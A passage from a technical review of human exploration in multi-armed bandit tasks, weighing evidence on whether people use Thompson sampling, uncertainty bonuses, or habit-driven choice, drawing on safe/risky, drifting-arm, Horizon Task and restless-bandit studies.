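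In reply, Gershman and Tzovaras point to the model comparison, in which the hybrid formula beats the formula without V/TU. This is only a partial answer, because the V/TU term in this task mostly just distinguishes SS games from the others. With Tomov and colleagues' average weights, the choice function is nearly eight times as steep between two safe arms as between two risky ones. Any process that makes people more consistent in SS games, including the crude learner above, would therefore give the V/TU term a positive weight. The better fit is largely the same evidence as the difference in slopes.

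Fitting the RR games separately would be a sharper test. For a strict Thompson sampler, the slope between two risky arms rises from 0.19 after one try of each to 0.40 after five. For the halfway learner, it rises only from 0.29 to 0.34. The published weights can't show which learner people resemble more, because the SS games largely determine the weight on V/TU.

Poorer learning can't explain everything in these data. It doesn't explain why people lean towards a risky arm over a safe one, unless the errors in learning are lopsided.

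### Two dopamine genes

Gershman and Tzovaras used a genetic database to study how dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, affects exploration. Some theories treat the dopamine response to new things as an uncertainty bonus. Others hold that dopamine in the striatum, a deep brain structure, controls how randomly people choose. Researchers had not separated these two roles experimentally.

They compared people with different variants of two genes. COMT codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine and matters mostly in the prefrontal cortex. The 89 carriers of its Met variant probably have more dopamine there than the 27 people without it. The other gene codes for DARPP-32, a protein that affects how neurons in the striatum respond to dopamine. The 68 people with two copies of its T variant probably have stronger dopamine transmission in the striatum than the 48 people with at least one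 copy of the C variant.

Carriers of the Met variant shifted further towards the risky arm (F = 8.06, p < 0.005). They also chose more randomly in all conditions, but total uncertainty affected their slopes no more than it affected other people's (p = 0.37). This agrees with a 2009 study by Frank and colleagues, which linked the same variant to exploring uncertain options, although its task could not separate directed from random exploration.

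Participants with the T/T genotype of the DARPP-32 gene showed a larger difference in slope between SS and RR games (F = 21.33, p < 0.0001), mainly because their choices between safe arms were more consistent. They also shifted less towards risky arms (F = 5.24, p < 0.05), but this difference was no longer significant when Gershman and Tzovaras replaced the conditions with the RU term of the hybrid model (p = 0.56).

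Only the slope result bears on Thompson sampling, and it is hard to interpret. Gershman and Tzovaras describe the T/T group as showing less random exploration. Yet the group's weight on V/TU was higher, and people with a higher weight also change their slope more as total uncertainty changes. Both descriptions follow from the formula, because a larger weight makes choices more consistent at any given level of uncertainty and also widens the difference in slope between certain and uncertain games. The group difference came mostly from games with two safe arms, where there is nothing left to learn after two tries, so it is simpler to say that the T/T group made fewer mistakes when the answer was obvious.

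Gershman and Tzovaras acknowledge that 116 people is a small sample for this kind of genetics, and they call for a larger replication. One side of the COMT comparison had only 27 people. The genetic results give some reason to think that the intercept and the slope have partly different causes, but they support little beyond that.

### A taste for risk

A rival explanation for the shift towards risky arms is that some people may just enjoy the gamble. Learners know less about a risky arm, but its payouts are also more exciting, so these people would choose it as often even with nothing left to learn.

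Gershman and Tzovaras describe a subtler version, in which a person has no taste for risk but learns more from good surprises than from bad ones. Suppose a risky arm pays 4 or −4 points equally often, so that its average is 0, and a safe arm always pays 0. She moves her estimate 40% of the way towards a payout that is better than expected, and 20% of the way towards one that is worse. Her estimate for the risky arm then settles, on average, at about 1.3 points, where the upward and downward moves balance, while her estimate for the safe arm stays at 0. She prefers the risky arm because she overrates it, and fitting the hybrid model to her choices will give a positive weight on RU.

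On this account, the T/T group would have to learn less from gains, relative to losses, than the other group. Gershman and Tzovaras note that this appears to be the opposite of what Frank and colleagues found, and leave the discrepancy unresolved. Gershman and Tzovaras assumed ideal learning throughout, and their data alone cannot separate unequal learning from a real preference for uncertain arms.

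The task could still separate a bonus for uncertainty from a taste for risk. Before the first choice of a game, the ideal learner is equally uncertain about both arms, with a standard deviation of 10 for each, whatever their labels. A bonus for uncertainty therefore predicts no preference on the first trial, while a taste for risk predicts one. Later in the game, the bonus for a risky arm should shrink as its standard deviation falls from 3.7 points after one try to 1.8 after five, but there is no reason to expect a taste for risk to fade. The published tests use neither contrast, because Gershman and Tzovaras pool the trials of each game when they compare intercepts, and no formula in their model table includes a constant preference for arms marked R.

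A preference for risk could undermine the evidence for directed exploration, but it doesn't weaken the slope effect. If it explained the whole shift, the case for Thompson sampling would be stronger, because people could be sampling from their beliefs while also preferring risky options.

### Uncertainty from drift

Fan and colleagues gave every arm the same payout spread and labelled each one as stable or fluctuating. A stable arm keeps the same average throughout a game, while a fluctuating arm's average takes a small random step on each trial. Participants read what the labels meant and practised before they started.

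A learner stays uncertain about an arm whose average payout drifts, because each step of drift makes her old information less useful. Suppose, for illustration, that payouts have a variance of 16 and the average drifts with a variance of 4 per trial. The standard deviation of her estimate for the fluctuating arm then never falls below about 3.2 points, even if she picks it every time. For a stable arm, it falls to 1.8 after five tries and keeps falling with more. Fan and colleagues describe this as varying epistemic uncertainty (what the person doesn't know) while holding aleatory uncertainty (the noise in payouts around the current average) constant.

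Fan and colleagues registered their design and main analysis in advance, then ran the task online with 501 people and again with another 484. Each person made about 300 choices. People in the larger group chose the better arm about 80% of the time. In both groups the intercept shifted towards the fluctuating arm (p = 0.013 and p = 0.001), and total uncertainty affected the slope (p < 0.001 in both). The intercept did not differ between games with two stable arms and games with two fluctuating arms, and the slope did not depend on which side the fluctuating arm was on. The effects also held in trials 4 to 10 alone, so they are unlikely to come from people trying out both arms at the start.

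The shift towards the uncertain arm is real but very small. When the two estimates were equal, people in both groups chose the fluctuating arm over the stable one about 51% of the time. The weights from Tomov and colleagues imply a much stronger pull in the safe/risky task, where people would choose a risky arm over an equally good safe one 74% of the time after one try and 62% after five. The test statistics differ in the same direction, with an intercept effect of F = 40 for Gershman and Tzovaras's 116 people but only F = 6 for Fan and colleagues' 501, who made more than four times as many choices.

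Fan and colleagues present their design as a way to remove interference from risk aversion, which could make people avoid an uncertain arm that they would otherwise explore. If risk aversion had been hiding part of the bonus in the safe/risky task, the preference for uncertain arms should have grown once the payout spread was equal, but it seems to have shrunk. Part of the reason may be that the difference in uncertainty is smaller between fluctuating and stable arms than between risky and safe ones. But the result is also consistent with people choosing risky arms partly because they liked risk. Even the drift task doesn't entirely exclude a taste for risk, because a fluctuating arm's payouts still range more widely over a game, and people might like that for its own sake.

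Fan and colleagues contradict themselves about how the choice curve changed when both arms fluctuated. They describe it as steeper than the curve for two stable arms, but in the same passage they write that people chose more randomly, closer to 50/50, which would make it flatter. A steeper curve would be evidence against Thompson sampling. Their trial-by-trial model supports a flatter curve, since the weight on V/TU was clearly positive in both groups, and with a positive weight the curve gets flatter as total uncertainty rises. "Steeper" is therefore probably a mistake. The difference in slope was moderate. In the group of 501, slopes ranged from roughly 1.8 to 2.4, and the gap between the two conditions was 0.42, or about a fifth. In the group of 484, the gap was 0.18, or about a tenth.

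This smaller change in uncertainty is more informative than the huge one in the safe/risky task. In Fan and colleagues' version, even two stable arms have noisy payouts, so people have to learn in every condition and no game becomes trivial after two tries. The V/TU term therefore can't simply reflect which games are easy.

People may still learn less well when the arms fluctuate, though. A moving average is harder to follow than a fixed one, and a person who misjudges how fast it moves will have estimates that stray further from the filter's. Fan and colleagues found that the hybrid model fitted better in both groups than models that learn at a constant rate, like the halfway learner. This counts against the crudest version of the objection, but people could still adjust their learning rate imperfectly, and more imperfectly when the arms fluctuate.

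### What people say they know

Fan and colleagues also asked the group of 484 to guess, at the end of each game, how many points a machine would give next and to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. These answers provide a measure of learning that doesn't rely on choices.

People's guesses followed the filter's estimates well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, and the difference between their guesses for the two arms correlated at 0.78 with V. Their confidence followed the filter's uncertainty much more loosely. Confidence correlated at −0.24 with the posterior standard deviation, and the difference in confidence correlated at 0.42 with relative uncertainty.

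People's guesses match the filter's estimates well enough to justify using it, but researchers can still mistake errors in learning for randomness in choosing. The looser match for confidence is more troubling, because a person using Thompson sampling draws from her own beliefs, with her own uncertainty. If her uncertainty differs from the filter's, the TU that researchers calculate only roughly approximates the one she uses. The weak correlation may come partly from the ratings, since people use a 10-point scale in different ways and Fan and colleagues collected ratings only once per game. They feared that asking on every trial would change how people explored.

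Their study was mainly about how anxiety affects exploration. They gave participants two standard questionnaires and found four factors in the answers. One was somatic anxiety, the tendency to feel anxiety in the body as sweating, trembling or a racing heart. People who scored higher on it were less drawn to the more uncertain arm (p = 0.034 and p = 0.032 in the two groups). Their choices also followed the estimated values more closely, whatever the uncertainty (p < 0.001 in both), and their confidence ratings reflected differences in uncertainty less well. The p-values are not corrected for the number of tests, but the same pattern appeared in two large groups, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

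None of the anxiety factors reliably changed the weight on V/TU, but the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that uncertainty-scaled randomness is a separate process unaffected by anxiety. In the group of 501, the effect of somatic anxiety on the V/TU weight was 0.04, with a standard error of 0.10, so the data don't exclude an effect as large as the one on V, which was 0.22. The weights on V and V/TU also overlap statistically, which makes it harder to assign an effect to one of them.

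All of these analyses depend on a model of learning, because V, RU and TU are its outputs. Fan and colleagues' filter allows for drift where the experiment has drift, and Gershman and Tzovaras's filter assumes fixed averages because the averages in their experiments were fixed, but people may not see the task that way. *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World* builds on earlier evidence that a model in which people believe the arms may change describes their learning best, even when the arms don't change. It aims to test whether the size of the uncertainty bonus depends on the learning model a researcher assumes. The choice of learning model could also affect the slope. Someone who suspects that a risky arm's average might move will stay uncertain about it longer than the filter does, and she will keep choosing variably after ten trials.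 If she is a Thompson sampler, the filter will make her look noisier than she is.

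## Experiments that vary how many choices remain

Experimenters can rely less on a model of learning by giving people the same information in two situations and changing only how many choices they have left. Thompson sampling depends only on beliefs, so it predicts the same behaviour in both.

Robert Wilson and colleagues made this comparison possible with the Horizon Task, which they introduced in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014).

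### Four forced choices, then one or six free ones

In the original experiment, 31 Princeton students played 320 games each, with a new pair of slot machines in every game. Payouts were whole numbers from 1 to 100 and varied around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points. One machine's average was 40 or 60, and the other's was between 4 and 30 points higher or lower. The instructions told participants that the averages stayed the same within a game and that one machine was always better.

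For the first four trials the computer picked the arm, and the student pressed a key to see what it paid. In "unequal" games she saw one payout from one arm and three from the other, and in "equal" games she saw two from each. Then she had either one or six free choices, and she could see which from the start by the length of the machines on the screen. Every payout stayed on the screen, so she didn't have to remember them.

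When people choose freely, they keep returning to the arm that looks better, which links reward to uncertainty. The forced choices break this link. The experimenter decides how often the student sees each arm, regardless of its rewards, and the less familiar arm looks better about as often as it looks worse.

This protection lasts only until the first free choice, so researchers analyse only that one. It is also the only point where the number of choices ahead is the sole difference between short and long games. Choices became less variable over the six free choices of a long game, but this doesn't help tell the explanations apart, because the student's uncertainty and the number of choices left shrink together.

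The one-choice game is a baseline, since nothing a participant learns from that choice can help her later. If she still prefers the less familiar arm, she may like uncertainty, and if her choices still vary, she may be careless. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, a drug study that used the task, notes that comparing each person's long and short games controls for both.

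### More choices, more exploration

The standard analysis assumes that a person compares the arms with a formula and takes the right-hand arm when the result is above zero:

ΔQ = ΔR + AΔI + b + n

Here ΔR is the difference between the average payouts she has seen, right minus left. ΔI is 1 if the right arm is less familiar, −1 if the left arm is, and 0 in equal games. A is the information bonus in points, b is a preference for one side of the screen, and n is random noise with standard deviation σ. In long games, directed exploration appears as a larger A, which shifts the choice function sideways, and horizon-driven random exploration appears as a larger σ, which flattens it.

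The information bonus was larger in long games for 25 of the 30 people in the analysis, and noise was larger for 28. In long games, people were equally likely to choose either arm when the less familiar arm's average was 8 points lower.

Some bonus for the less familiar arm makes sense. Suppose someone with six choices left in an unequal game uses the first to look at one arm again, then stays with whichever arm looks better. If she judges the arms only by the payouts she has seen, one more payout typically moves her estimate by 5.7 points for the less familiar arm but only 2.3 for the other. On these assumptions, she should start with the less familiar arm unless its average is more than about 4 points lower. The original study computed the fully optimal policy and also found that people's bonus was larger than optimal.

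The optimal policy has no noise, so in principle people lose points by choosing variably. Wilson and colleagues suggested that random exploration might partly make up for a badly set bonus, since the right bonus is hard to work out.

The group result is robust, although an individual's scores have poor retest reliability. Wang and Wilson found both effects again in 65 students at the University of Arizona. They measured variability as the share of equal games in which a person chose the arm with the lower average, and this share rose clearly in long games (t = 7.99). *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* reports a similar result from a different horizon task. With more choices ahead, people chose the best-looking arm less often, and more often chose low-value arms and arms they had seen less of.

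### The case against strict Thompson sampling

Suppose that a student starts with no idea of the arms' averages and knows that the payout variance is 64. After two payouts from each arm, the posterior variance of each is 32, so TU is 8. If the payouts from one arm average 8 points higher, V/TU is 1, and strict Thompson sampling predicts that she chooses that arm 84% of the time. The calculation doesn't use the number of choices left, so the prediction is the same in short and long games.

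People's choice functions were much flatter in long games. In Wang and Wilson's data, the noise they classify as random rose by about 7 points from short to long games, nearly as much as the total noise that strict Thompson sampling predicts in an equal game.

Thompson sampling also fails to predict the shift towards the less familiar arm, because when beliefs about both arms are Gaussian, it never chooses the arm with the lower estimated mean reward more than half the time.

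The same argument rules out softmax and UCB if their parameters, γ and β, stay fixed. But those parameters could differ between short and long games, while the strict version of Thompson sampling has no parameters to vary. The looser version, Φ(w₃V/TU), can produce a flatter curve if w₃ is smaller in long games, but this doesn't explain why w₃ changes. One possible reason is that people average several draws per arm when only one choice remains, and fewer when they can correct a mistake later. That would explain the extra variability but not the larger bonus.

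A defender of the strict rule could instead deny that people's beliefs are the same in short and long games. The student knows the length of the game from the start, so she might study the payouts less carefully when she has six choices to come. Her uncertainty would then be greater in long games, and sampling from her beliefs would make her choices more variable. But she would have to be very inattentive for the effect to be large. To double her total uncertainty, she would have to learn no more from two payouts than she normally would from half of one, even though all the payouts stay on the screen.

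### Versions of the rule that look ahead

Thompson sampling can be changed to take the horizon into account. Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, in *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019), start from the observation that drawing an arm's true average is like imagining that you have seen endless payouts from it. In a short game, that is far more than anyone could learn. Their simplest alternative has the learner imagine only the payouts she could still see. With T choices left, she goes through three steps:

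1. She imagines T − 1 further payouts from each arm, based on what she currently believes.
2. She updates her estimate of each arm as if these payouts were real.
3. She chooses the arm with the higher updated estimate.

On the last choice she has no payouts to imagine, so she takes the arm with the higher current estimate. A plain Thompson sampler would still explore, even though exploring could not help her. The table shows both rules applied to an equal game in the Horizon Task, with averages 8 points apart and no starting belief about the arms.

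| Choices left | Thompson sampling picks the better-looking arm | The look-ahead version picks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 96% |
| 3 | 84% | 92% |
| 6 | 84% | 88% |
| 20 | 84% | 85% |

The look-ahead rule correctly predicts that choices are more variable when more of them remain. It also predicts that people never take the worse-looking arm in a one-choice game. They sometimes do, but a little carelessness could account for that. The larger problem is that the rule doesn't produce an information bonus. Each updated estimate varies around the current one, so with two arms the rule still splits its choices evenly when the current estimates are equal, and it never chooses the worse-looking arm more often than the other.

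Min and colleagues also describe more elaborate versions, in which the learner imagines whole sequences of payouts and works out the best use of her remaining choices, with penalties that cancel the advantage of knowing the future. The family runs from plain Thompson sampling to the optimal policy, and rules closer to the optimal policy need more calculation. The researchers designed these rules for computers and tested them in simulations.

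Wilson, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep exploration as a unifying account of explore-exploit behavior*, propose that people do something similar. In their model, a person mentally simulates a few possible futures, each running far ahead, and chooses based on the outcomes. Trying an unfamiliar arm may give her one disappointing payout, but if the arm turns out to be good, she can choose it for the rest of the game. Simulations that run to the end of the game can include this benefit, which produces directed exploration. Because she runs only a few simulations, chance affects which arm comes out ahead, which produces random exploration.

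The model implies that people who run more simulations should explore in a more directed and less random way, and should take longer to choose. Wilson and colleagues found this trade-off both between people and within the same person. Wang (2020), in *An Investigation of Decision Noise and Horizon-Adaptive Exploration in the Explore-Exploit Dilemma*, tested the idea in a problem where people decide when to stop, and found that it accounted for changes in both their stopping threshold and their variability. The timing evidence is only suggestive, because many models of choice predict that a person who thinks for longer makes fewer random errors. The number of simulations also can't fully explain the horizon effect, because running more of them increases directed exploration but reduces random exploration, and people in long games do more of both. In this theory, the extra exploration has to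 come mostly from how far ahead the simulations run.

Deep exploration resembles Thompson sampling in that its randomness comes from imagining possibilities. But the person samples whole futures instead of one value for each arm, so evidence for deep exploration is not evidence for Thompson's rule.

All of these repairs have trouble explaining a finding by Sadeghiyeh and colleagues (2018), which Wang describes. People saw the payouts without pressing any keys to get them. In this passive version, the horizon changed neither directed nor random exploration, even among people who had already played the active version. The information was the same, so a rule that depends only on beliefs and the number of choices left predicts the same behaviour in both versions. Perhaps people form different beliefs about payouts they have produced themselves, or perhaps, as Wang favours, acting affects how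 they value the arms. Either way, exploration in the Horizon Task depends on something that none of the formulas includes.

### Gains, losses and a liking for uncertainty

In the safe/risky task, a taste for risk could be mistaken for directed exploration. The Horizon Task separates the two better, because a person who simply likes uncertain options should like them as much with one choice left as with six. Only someone who wants information should prefer them more in long games.

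*Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* applies this logic to gains and losses. Thirty-nine people played one block of games in which the arms added points and another in which they subtracted them. The analysis included the 34 who performed above chance in both. People often avoid uncertainty when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. If directed exploration were just a liking for uncertainty, the effect of the horizon might well have differed between the two blocks.

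In long games people chose the less familiar arm more often (p = 0.004), and the increase was about the same for gains and losses (p = 0.54 for the difference). They also chose the arm with the lower average more often in long games, with no reliable difference between the gain and loss blocks. People also favoured the less familiar arm more when they were losing points, in both short and long games. The evidence in the raw choices was modest (p = 0.046 on a one-sided test), but the fitted information bonus was larger for losses in 98.7% of the samples from the model's posterior.

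This constant lean could come from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which the value of each extra point falls as a gain or loss gets bigger. It could also come from starting beliefs. Suppose a person expects arms to pay about 30 points, with a standard deviation of 20. She then sees one payout of 60 from one arm and three payouts averaging 60 from the other. She estimates 55.9 for the first arm and 58.5 for the second, because one payout changes her estimate less than three do. The less familiar arm looks 2.6 points worse. If she instead expects to lose about 30 points and sees losses of 60, the same arithmetic makes the less familiar arm look 2.6 points better.

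Under prospect theory, the lean should weaken as gains and losses get larger, because the value curve bends most near zero. If the lean comes from starting beliefs, it should strengthen, because larger payouts are further from what the person expected. In the example, the gap is only 0.9 points when gains average 40 instead of 60. The data favoured starting beliefs (p = 0.003 for the interaction), although the trend within gains alone was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

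A Thompson sampler with these starting beliefs would show the same constant lean, because the lean comes from her estimates and not from how she chooses. The lean is therefore not evidence against Thompson sampling, but the extra preference for the less familiar arm in long games does count against it.

The noise in people's choices also gives Thompson sampling slight support. With no starting belief about the arms, total uncertainty is 9.2 after one payout from one arm and three from the other, and 8 after two from each, so Thompson sampling predicts about 15% more noise in unequal games. Noise was higher in unequal games in 97.4% of the posterior samples. But starting beliefs would have a similar effect without any Thompson sampling. Someone who has them moves their estimate of an arm only part of the way towards a single payout, so they respond less to it and look noisier to a researcher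 who works from the raw averages.

### Is the variability random?

Thompson sampling also predicts that a learner who makes new draws on every trial should sometimes choose differently when she faces exactly the same game twice. Studies of choice variability usually can't check this, because σ measures whatever the model doesn't explain. Wang and Wilson give the example of a person who avoids her favourite restaurant whenever an ex-partner walks in. She is following a strict rule, but her choices will look random to a researcher who doesn't know about the ex.

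The same could happen in a bandit task if a person gives extra weight to the latest payout. Her choices would look noisy under a model based on averages, even though she would make the same choice if she saw the same payouts again.

Wang and Wilson therefore had participants play games twice, several minutes apart, without telling them about the repeats. The forced choices and their payouts were identical both times. Participants played about 65 such pairs on average. They excluded 15 of the 80 participants because their accuracy at the end of long games was not clearly above chance, but including them did not change the main results.

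If the payouts on the screen fully determine a choice, the two copies always lead to the same one. If the choices are independent, and a person picks the lower arm with probability p, she chooses differently in the two copies with probability

2p(1 − p)

For example, someone who picks the lower arm 30% of the time should be inconsistent in 42% of pairs. Wang and Wilson calculated this rate separately for each difference in average payouts and for equal and unequal games, since the chance of picking the lower arm depends on both. People's inconsistency fell between the two extremes in every condition and differed reliably from both. People were also more inconsistent in long games than in short ones, so at least some of the extra variability did not come from the payouts on the screen.

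The researchers split the noise in the choice formula into a component that is the same in both copies of a game and one that changes each time. The repeated component accounted for about 14% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. They call the rest, up to 86%, random.

The 14% is a lower bound for two reasons. The first is the fitting method. When Wang and Wilson fitted choices simulated from known noise levels, the fit recovered the random component almost perfectly on average but underestimated the standard deviation of the repeated component by about 32%. If the group estimate has the same bias, correcting it raises the share to about 26%, which is still within the interval.

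The other reason is that their "random" component includes everything that differs between the two copies of a game. A person may look at the left machine first on one occasion and the right machine on the other, or may still be reacting to the previous game. These influences could be fully deterministic, but they would still count as random, because repeating a game measures only how much of the variability depends on what was on the screen in that game.

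If people only appeared random because they weighted the payouts in an odd but fixed way, most of the noise would repeat, and most of it didn't. But people could also be inconsistent because they make a different mistake each time they average the payouts. Wang and Wilson consider such errors a plausible source of the variability, particularly in long games, where the best choice is harder to work out.

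Both components grew by about the same proportion from short to long games. A weaker influence of reward on choice could explain this. Choices depend only on the sign of ΔQ, so halving the reward difference has the same effect as doubling everything else in the formula, including both kinds of noise. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism* supports this reading with response times. Halving the influence of reward would also double the information bonus in points, so directed and random exploration might increase together for the same reason. This explanation would work only for people who already lean towards the less familiar arm in short games. It also doesn't easily explain the brain-stimulation result in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, where only directed exploration changed.

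Changing the weight on reward differs from Thompson sampling, where the noise comes from the posterior. A person who has time to learn could put less weight on immediate reward without any change in her beliefs or uncertainty.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for hidden regularities in another way. They combined Horizon Task data from 1,392 people, more than 1.27 million trials in all, and compared a standard cognitive model with neural networks, which can learn patterns that no researcher specified in advance. If people's extra variability in long games came from a complicated rule that the standard model misses, a network should have been able to learn at least part of it and close the gap between long and short games.

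The networks predicted choices better overall than the standard model did, so the standard model was missing some structure. But they still predicted choices less well in long games than in short ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that the standard model's limits can't fully account for the extra variability, and that random exploration is substantially random.

This fits with Wang and Wilson's result, and the two methods make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Repeating a game detects any fixed response to the payouts, but it needs a special experiment and can't detect patterns across games. A network can search a very large set of ordinary data for regularities, but it finds only those that its inputs contain and that the data are rich enough to reveal. Neither method can detect the effects of things nobody recorded, such as where a person was looking or what she was thinking about.

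Unpredictability is also weaker evidence for sampling than it may seem. A softmax chooser with a smaller γ in long games, a person who makes random arithmetic errors, and someone who simulates a few possible futures would all be inconsistent across repeated games and hard for a network to predict. A sharper test of Thompson sampling would vary the number of forced payouts as well as the number of free choices, over a wider range than one to three. If the part of the noise that changes between copies of a game shrank in proportion to total uncertainty as people saw more payouts, it would behave as Thompson sampling requires at each horizon, and only its overall size would remain unexplained.

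## Model comparisons with drifting rewards, habits and uncertainty avoidance

In a restless bandit, each person makes hundreds of choices, but by the tenth trial every participant has a different history. Researchers therefore can't just compare choice functions between matched conditions, as they can with the one clean choice per game in the Horizon Task. Instead, they specify several complete models of how a person might learn and choose, and check which one best predicts each person's choices trial by trial. The result depends heavily on which models they include.

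### How researchers rank models

A complete model has a learning part, such as the Kalman filter, and a choice rule, such as softmax. The researcher gives the model a participant's choices and payouts. The log-likelihood, ln(L), is the sum of the log probabilities the model gave to the arms she chose. A computer searches for the parameter values that maximize it.

Suppose a person makes 200 choices among four arms. Pure guessing gives each choice a probability of 25% and a log-likelihood of −277. A model that gives each of her choices a probability of 50% scores −139. Adding a parameter to a model never lowers this score, because the computer can always switch the parameter off, so researchers charge for it. The Bayesian information criterion does this with the formula

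BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and lower values are better. With 200 choices, each extra parameter costs 5.3 points. To pay for itself in this example, it would have to raise the average probability from 50% to about 50.7%. Cross-validation is an alternative. The researcher fits the model to most of a person's data and scores it on the part left out, where a model that has merely fitted noise does badly.

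Both methods only rank the candidate models against each other. If a person follows a rule that is not among the candidates, one of them still ranks first, probably the one that best imitates that rule. For example, in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, people's choices best matched a learner that forgets, paired with a choice rule called knowledge gradient, which values an arm partly by how much one more payout from it would improve later choices. Most of the comparisons in this section did not include that rule, so it could not have ranked first in them.

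Researchers can check whether their method would identify the true model if it were among the candidates. In model recovery, they simulate choices from each candidate, fit all the candidates to the simulated data, and see whether the model that generated the data fits best. In parameter recovery, they check whether fitting a model returns the parameter values used in the simulation. *Parameter and Model Recovery of Reinforcement Learning Models for Restless Bandit Problems* (Danwitz, Mathar and colleagues, 2022) examined both for bandit tasks with drifting rewards, where researchers use fitted models to interpret brain scans and drug effects. Passing these checks doesn't show that the true model is among the candidates.

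Model comparison and parameter estimates can also lead to different conclusions. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* reports on a task where each decision takes two steps. The fitted bonus for uncertain options was generally above zero, but in some data sets model comparison could not determine whether the model needed a bonus at all. "Evidence for a bonus" can therefore mean a positive fitted weight or a better model comparison score, and a study may find only one of them.

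### Four drifting slot machines and no bonus

*Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006) set the pattern for later restless-bandit studies. Fourteen people had their brains scanned while they chose repeatedly between four slot machines that paid points exchangeable for money. Each machine's average payout drifted independently.

Daw and colleagues paired the same Kalman filter with three choice rules: epsilon-greedy, softmax, and softmax with an uncertainty bonus. Softmax fit clearly better than epsilon-greedy, so when people did not choose the machine that looked best, they still tended to avoid the worst ones. The best-fitting uncertainty bonus was negligible, which made the third model effectively plain softmax. Additional fits confirmed that this result did not depend on assumptions about which parameters all participants shared.

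In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 14 participants reported that they sometimes tried the different machines to work out which was paying best at the time. This is more deliberate than softmax, which does not choose machines in order to learn about them. The model classed 1,515 of 4,161 choices (36%) as exploratory, counting a choice whenever the person picked a machine other than the one with the highest estimate. Some of these choices were probably searches, and others may have been habits, lapses, or cases where the model's estimates differed from the person's beliefs.

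None of the three rules made choices more random when people were more uncertain, so the study didn't test Thompson sampling directly. But with four arms, a Thompson sampler favors arms it knows little about, and a fitted uncertainty bonus should capture at least some of that preference. The study found no such bonus, which is mild evidence against Thompson sampling too, unless something else in people's choices hid the preference.

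### Thompson sampling and a simpler rival join the contest

Maarten Speekenbrink and Emmanouil Konstantinidis included Thompson sampling among their choice rules in a restless-bandit experiment published in 2015, which used the task that Speekenbrink Lab describes. The four arms' average payouts started at −60, −20, 20 and 60 points, and the drift per trial and the payout noise each had a standard deviation of 4 points.

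Softmax, Thompson sampling and UCB treat a neglected arm differently. Suppose a learner has settled on the best arm, and she last tried the second-best one early on, when it looked 40 points worse. Her estimates stay 40 points apart, so under softmax her chance of going back never changes. But her uncertainty about the neglected arm grows on every trial. Considering only these two arms, a Thompson sampler has a 0.2% chance of going back ten trials after her last visit, 8% after fifty trials and 16% after a hundred. With β at 2, a UCB learner ignores the arm for 38 trials and chooses it on the 39th.

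*Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World* lists the 2015 experiment among those where a rule that accounts for uncertainty described people's choices better than one that ignores it. This finding conflicts with the 2006 result, but it doesn't show whether people use an uncertainty bonus or Thompson sampling, since both send people back to neglected arms.

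Win-stay, lose-shift, a much simpler rule, has described people's choices well when rewards drift. It repeats a choice after a good payout, switches after a bad one, and needs no estimate of uncertainty. In one experiment, 30 people played two bandit tasks, one in which reward values kept changing and another in which one arm was always better. The researchers compared the rule with other models, including epsilon-greedy, softmax, a version of UCB that uses only recent payouts, and a Kalman filter with Thompson sampling. Win-stay, lose-shift described most people best in the changing task, and softmax did in the other. When the researchers fitted each model to both tasks at once, softmax described most people best.

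In both tasks, other models fit most participants better than Thompson sampling did, which counts against it as a general description of how people explore. But the sample was only 30 people, and win-stay, lose-shift may be less crude than it looks. In the 2015 task, an ideal learner who stays with one arm soon gives 62% of the weight to the latest payout, 24% to the one before and 9% to the one before that. When average payouts change that fast, a person who reacts only to the last payout loses little information. A competent learner with a short memory could therefore be best fit by win-stay, lose-shift.

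### How habit can pass for uncertainty

None of the three rules in the 2006 study allowed for perseveration, the tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its outcome. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* included it when modeling the choices of 31 men who played a restless four-armed bandit under three drug conditions. The best model combined perseveration, a bonus for uncertain arms (directed exploration) and random exploration. L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, reduced directed exploration.

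Adding habit to a model can reveal an uncertainty bonus because habit and uncertainty are correlated in a restless bandit. The arm a person chose last is nearly always the one she knows best, and the others become more uncertain the longer she leaves them. Without a habit term in the model, a tendency to repeat choices will therefore look like uncertainty avoidance.

Suppose that a person in the 2015 task adds 3 points to the value of the arm she chose last, and gives each arm a bonus of half a point per point of standard deviation. Two arms have the same estimated reward, and she has been choosing one of them regularly. If she has skipped the other for one trial, its extra uncertainty adds 0.7 points, so she is more likely to repeat her choice. If she has skipped it for ten trials, the extra uncertainty adds 4.3 points, so she is more likely to switch. A model with a bonus but no habit uses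 the same weight on uncertainty in both situations. A negative weight would fit the first and a positive weight the second, so the estimate may be close to zero. This could explain why the 2006 study found no bonus, although the published result doesn't show whether it does.

Habit can also imitate Thompson sampling. A person might choose with constant noise (a standard deviation of 4 points) and again value the arm she chose last 2 points more. If one arm looks 2 points better than the other, she takes it 67% of the time early in a game, when her last choice is equally likely to have been either arm. The rate rises to 76% as she builds up streaks on that arm. Her rule hasn't changed, but her choices become more consistent while her total uncertainty falls, which is what Thompson sampling predicts. A researcher who fits a weight on V/TU and leaves out habit would probably find a positive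 weight.

Win-stay, lose-shift causes the opposite mistake. Someone who reacts strongly to a bad payout leaves an arm she knows well for one she hasn't tried lately, even if the familiar arm still has the higher estimated reward. A model without this reaction can explain the switch only as uncertainty seeking or noise.

### What people believe about change

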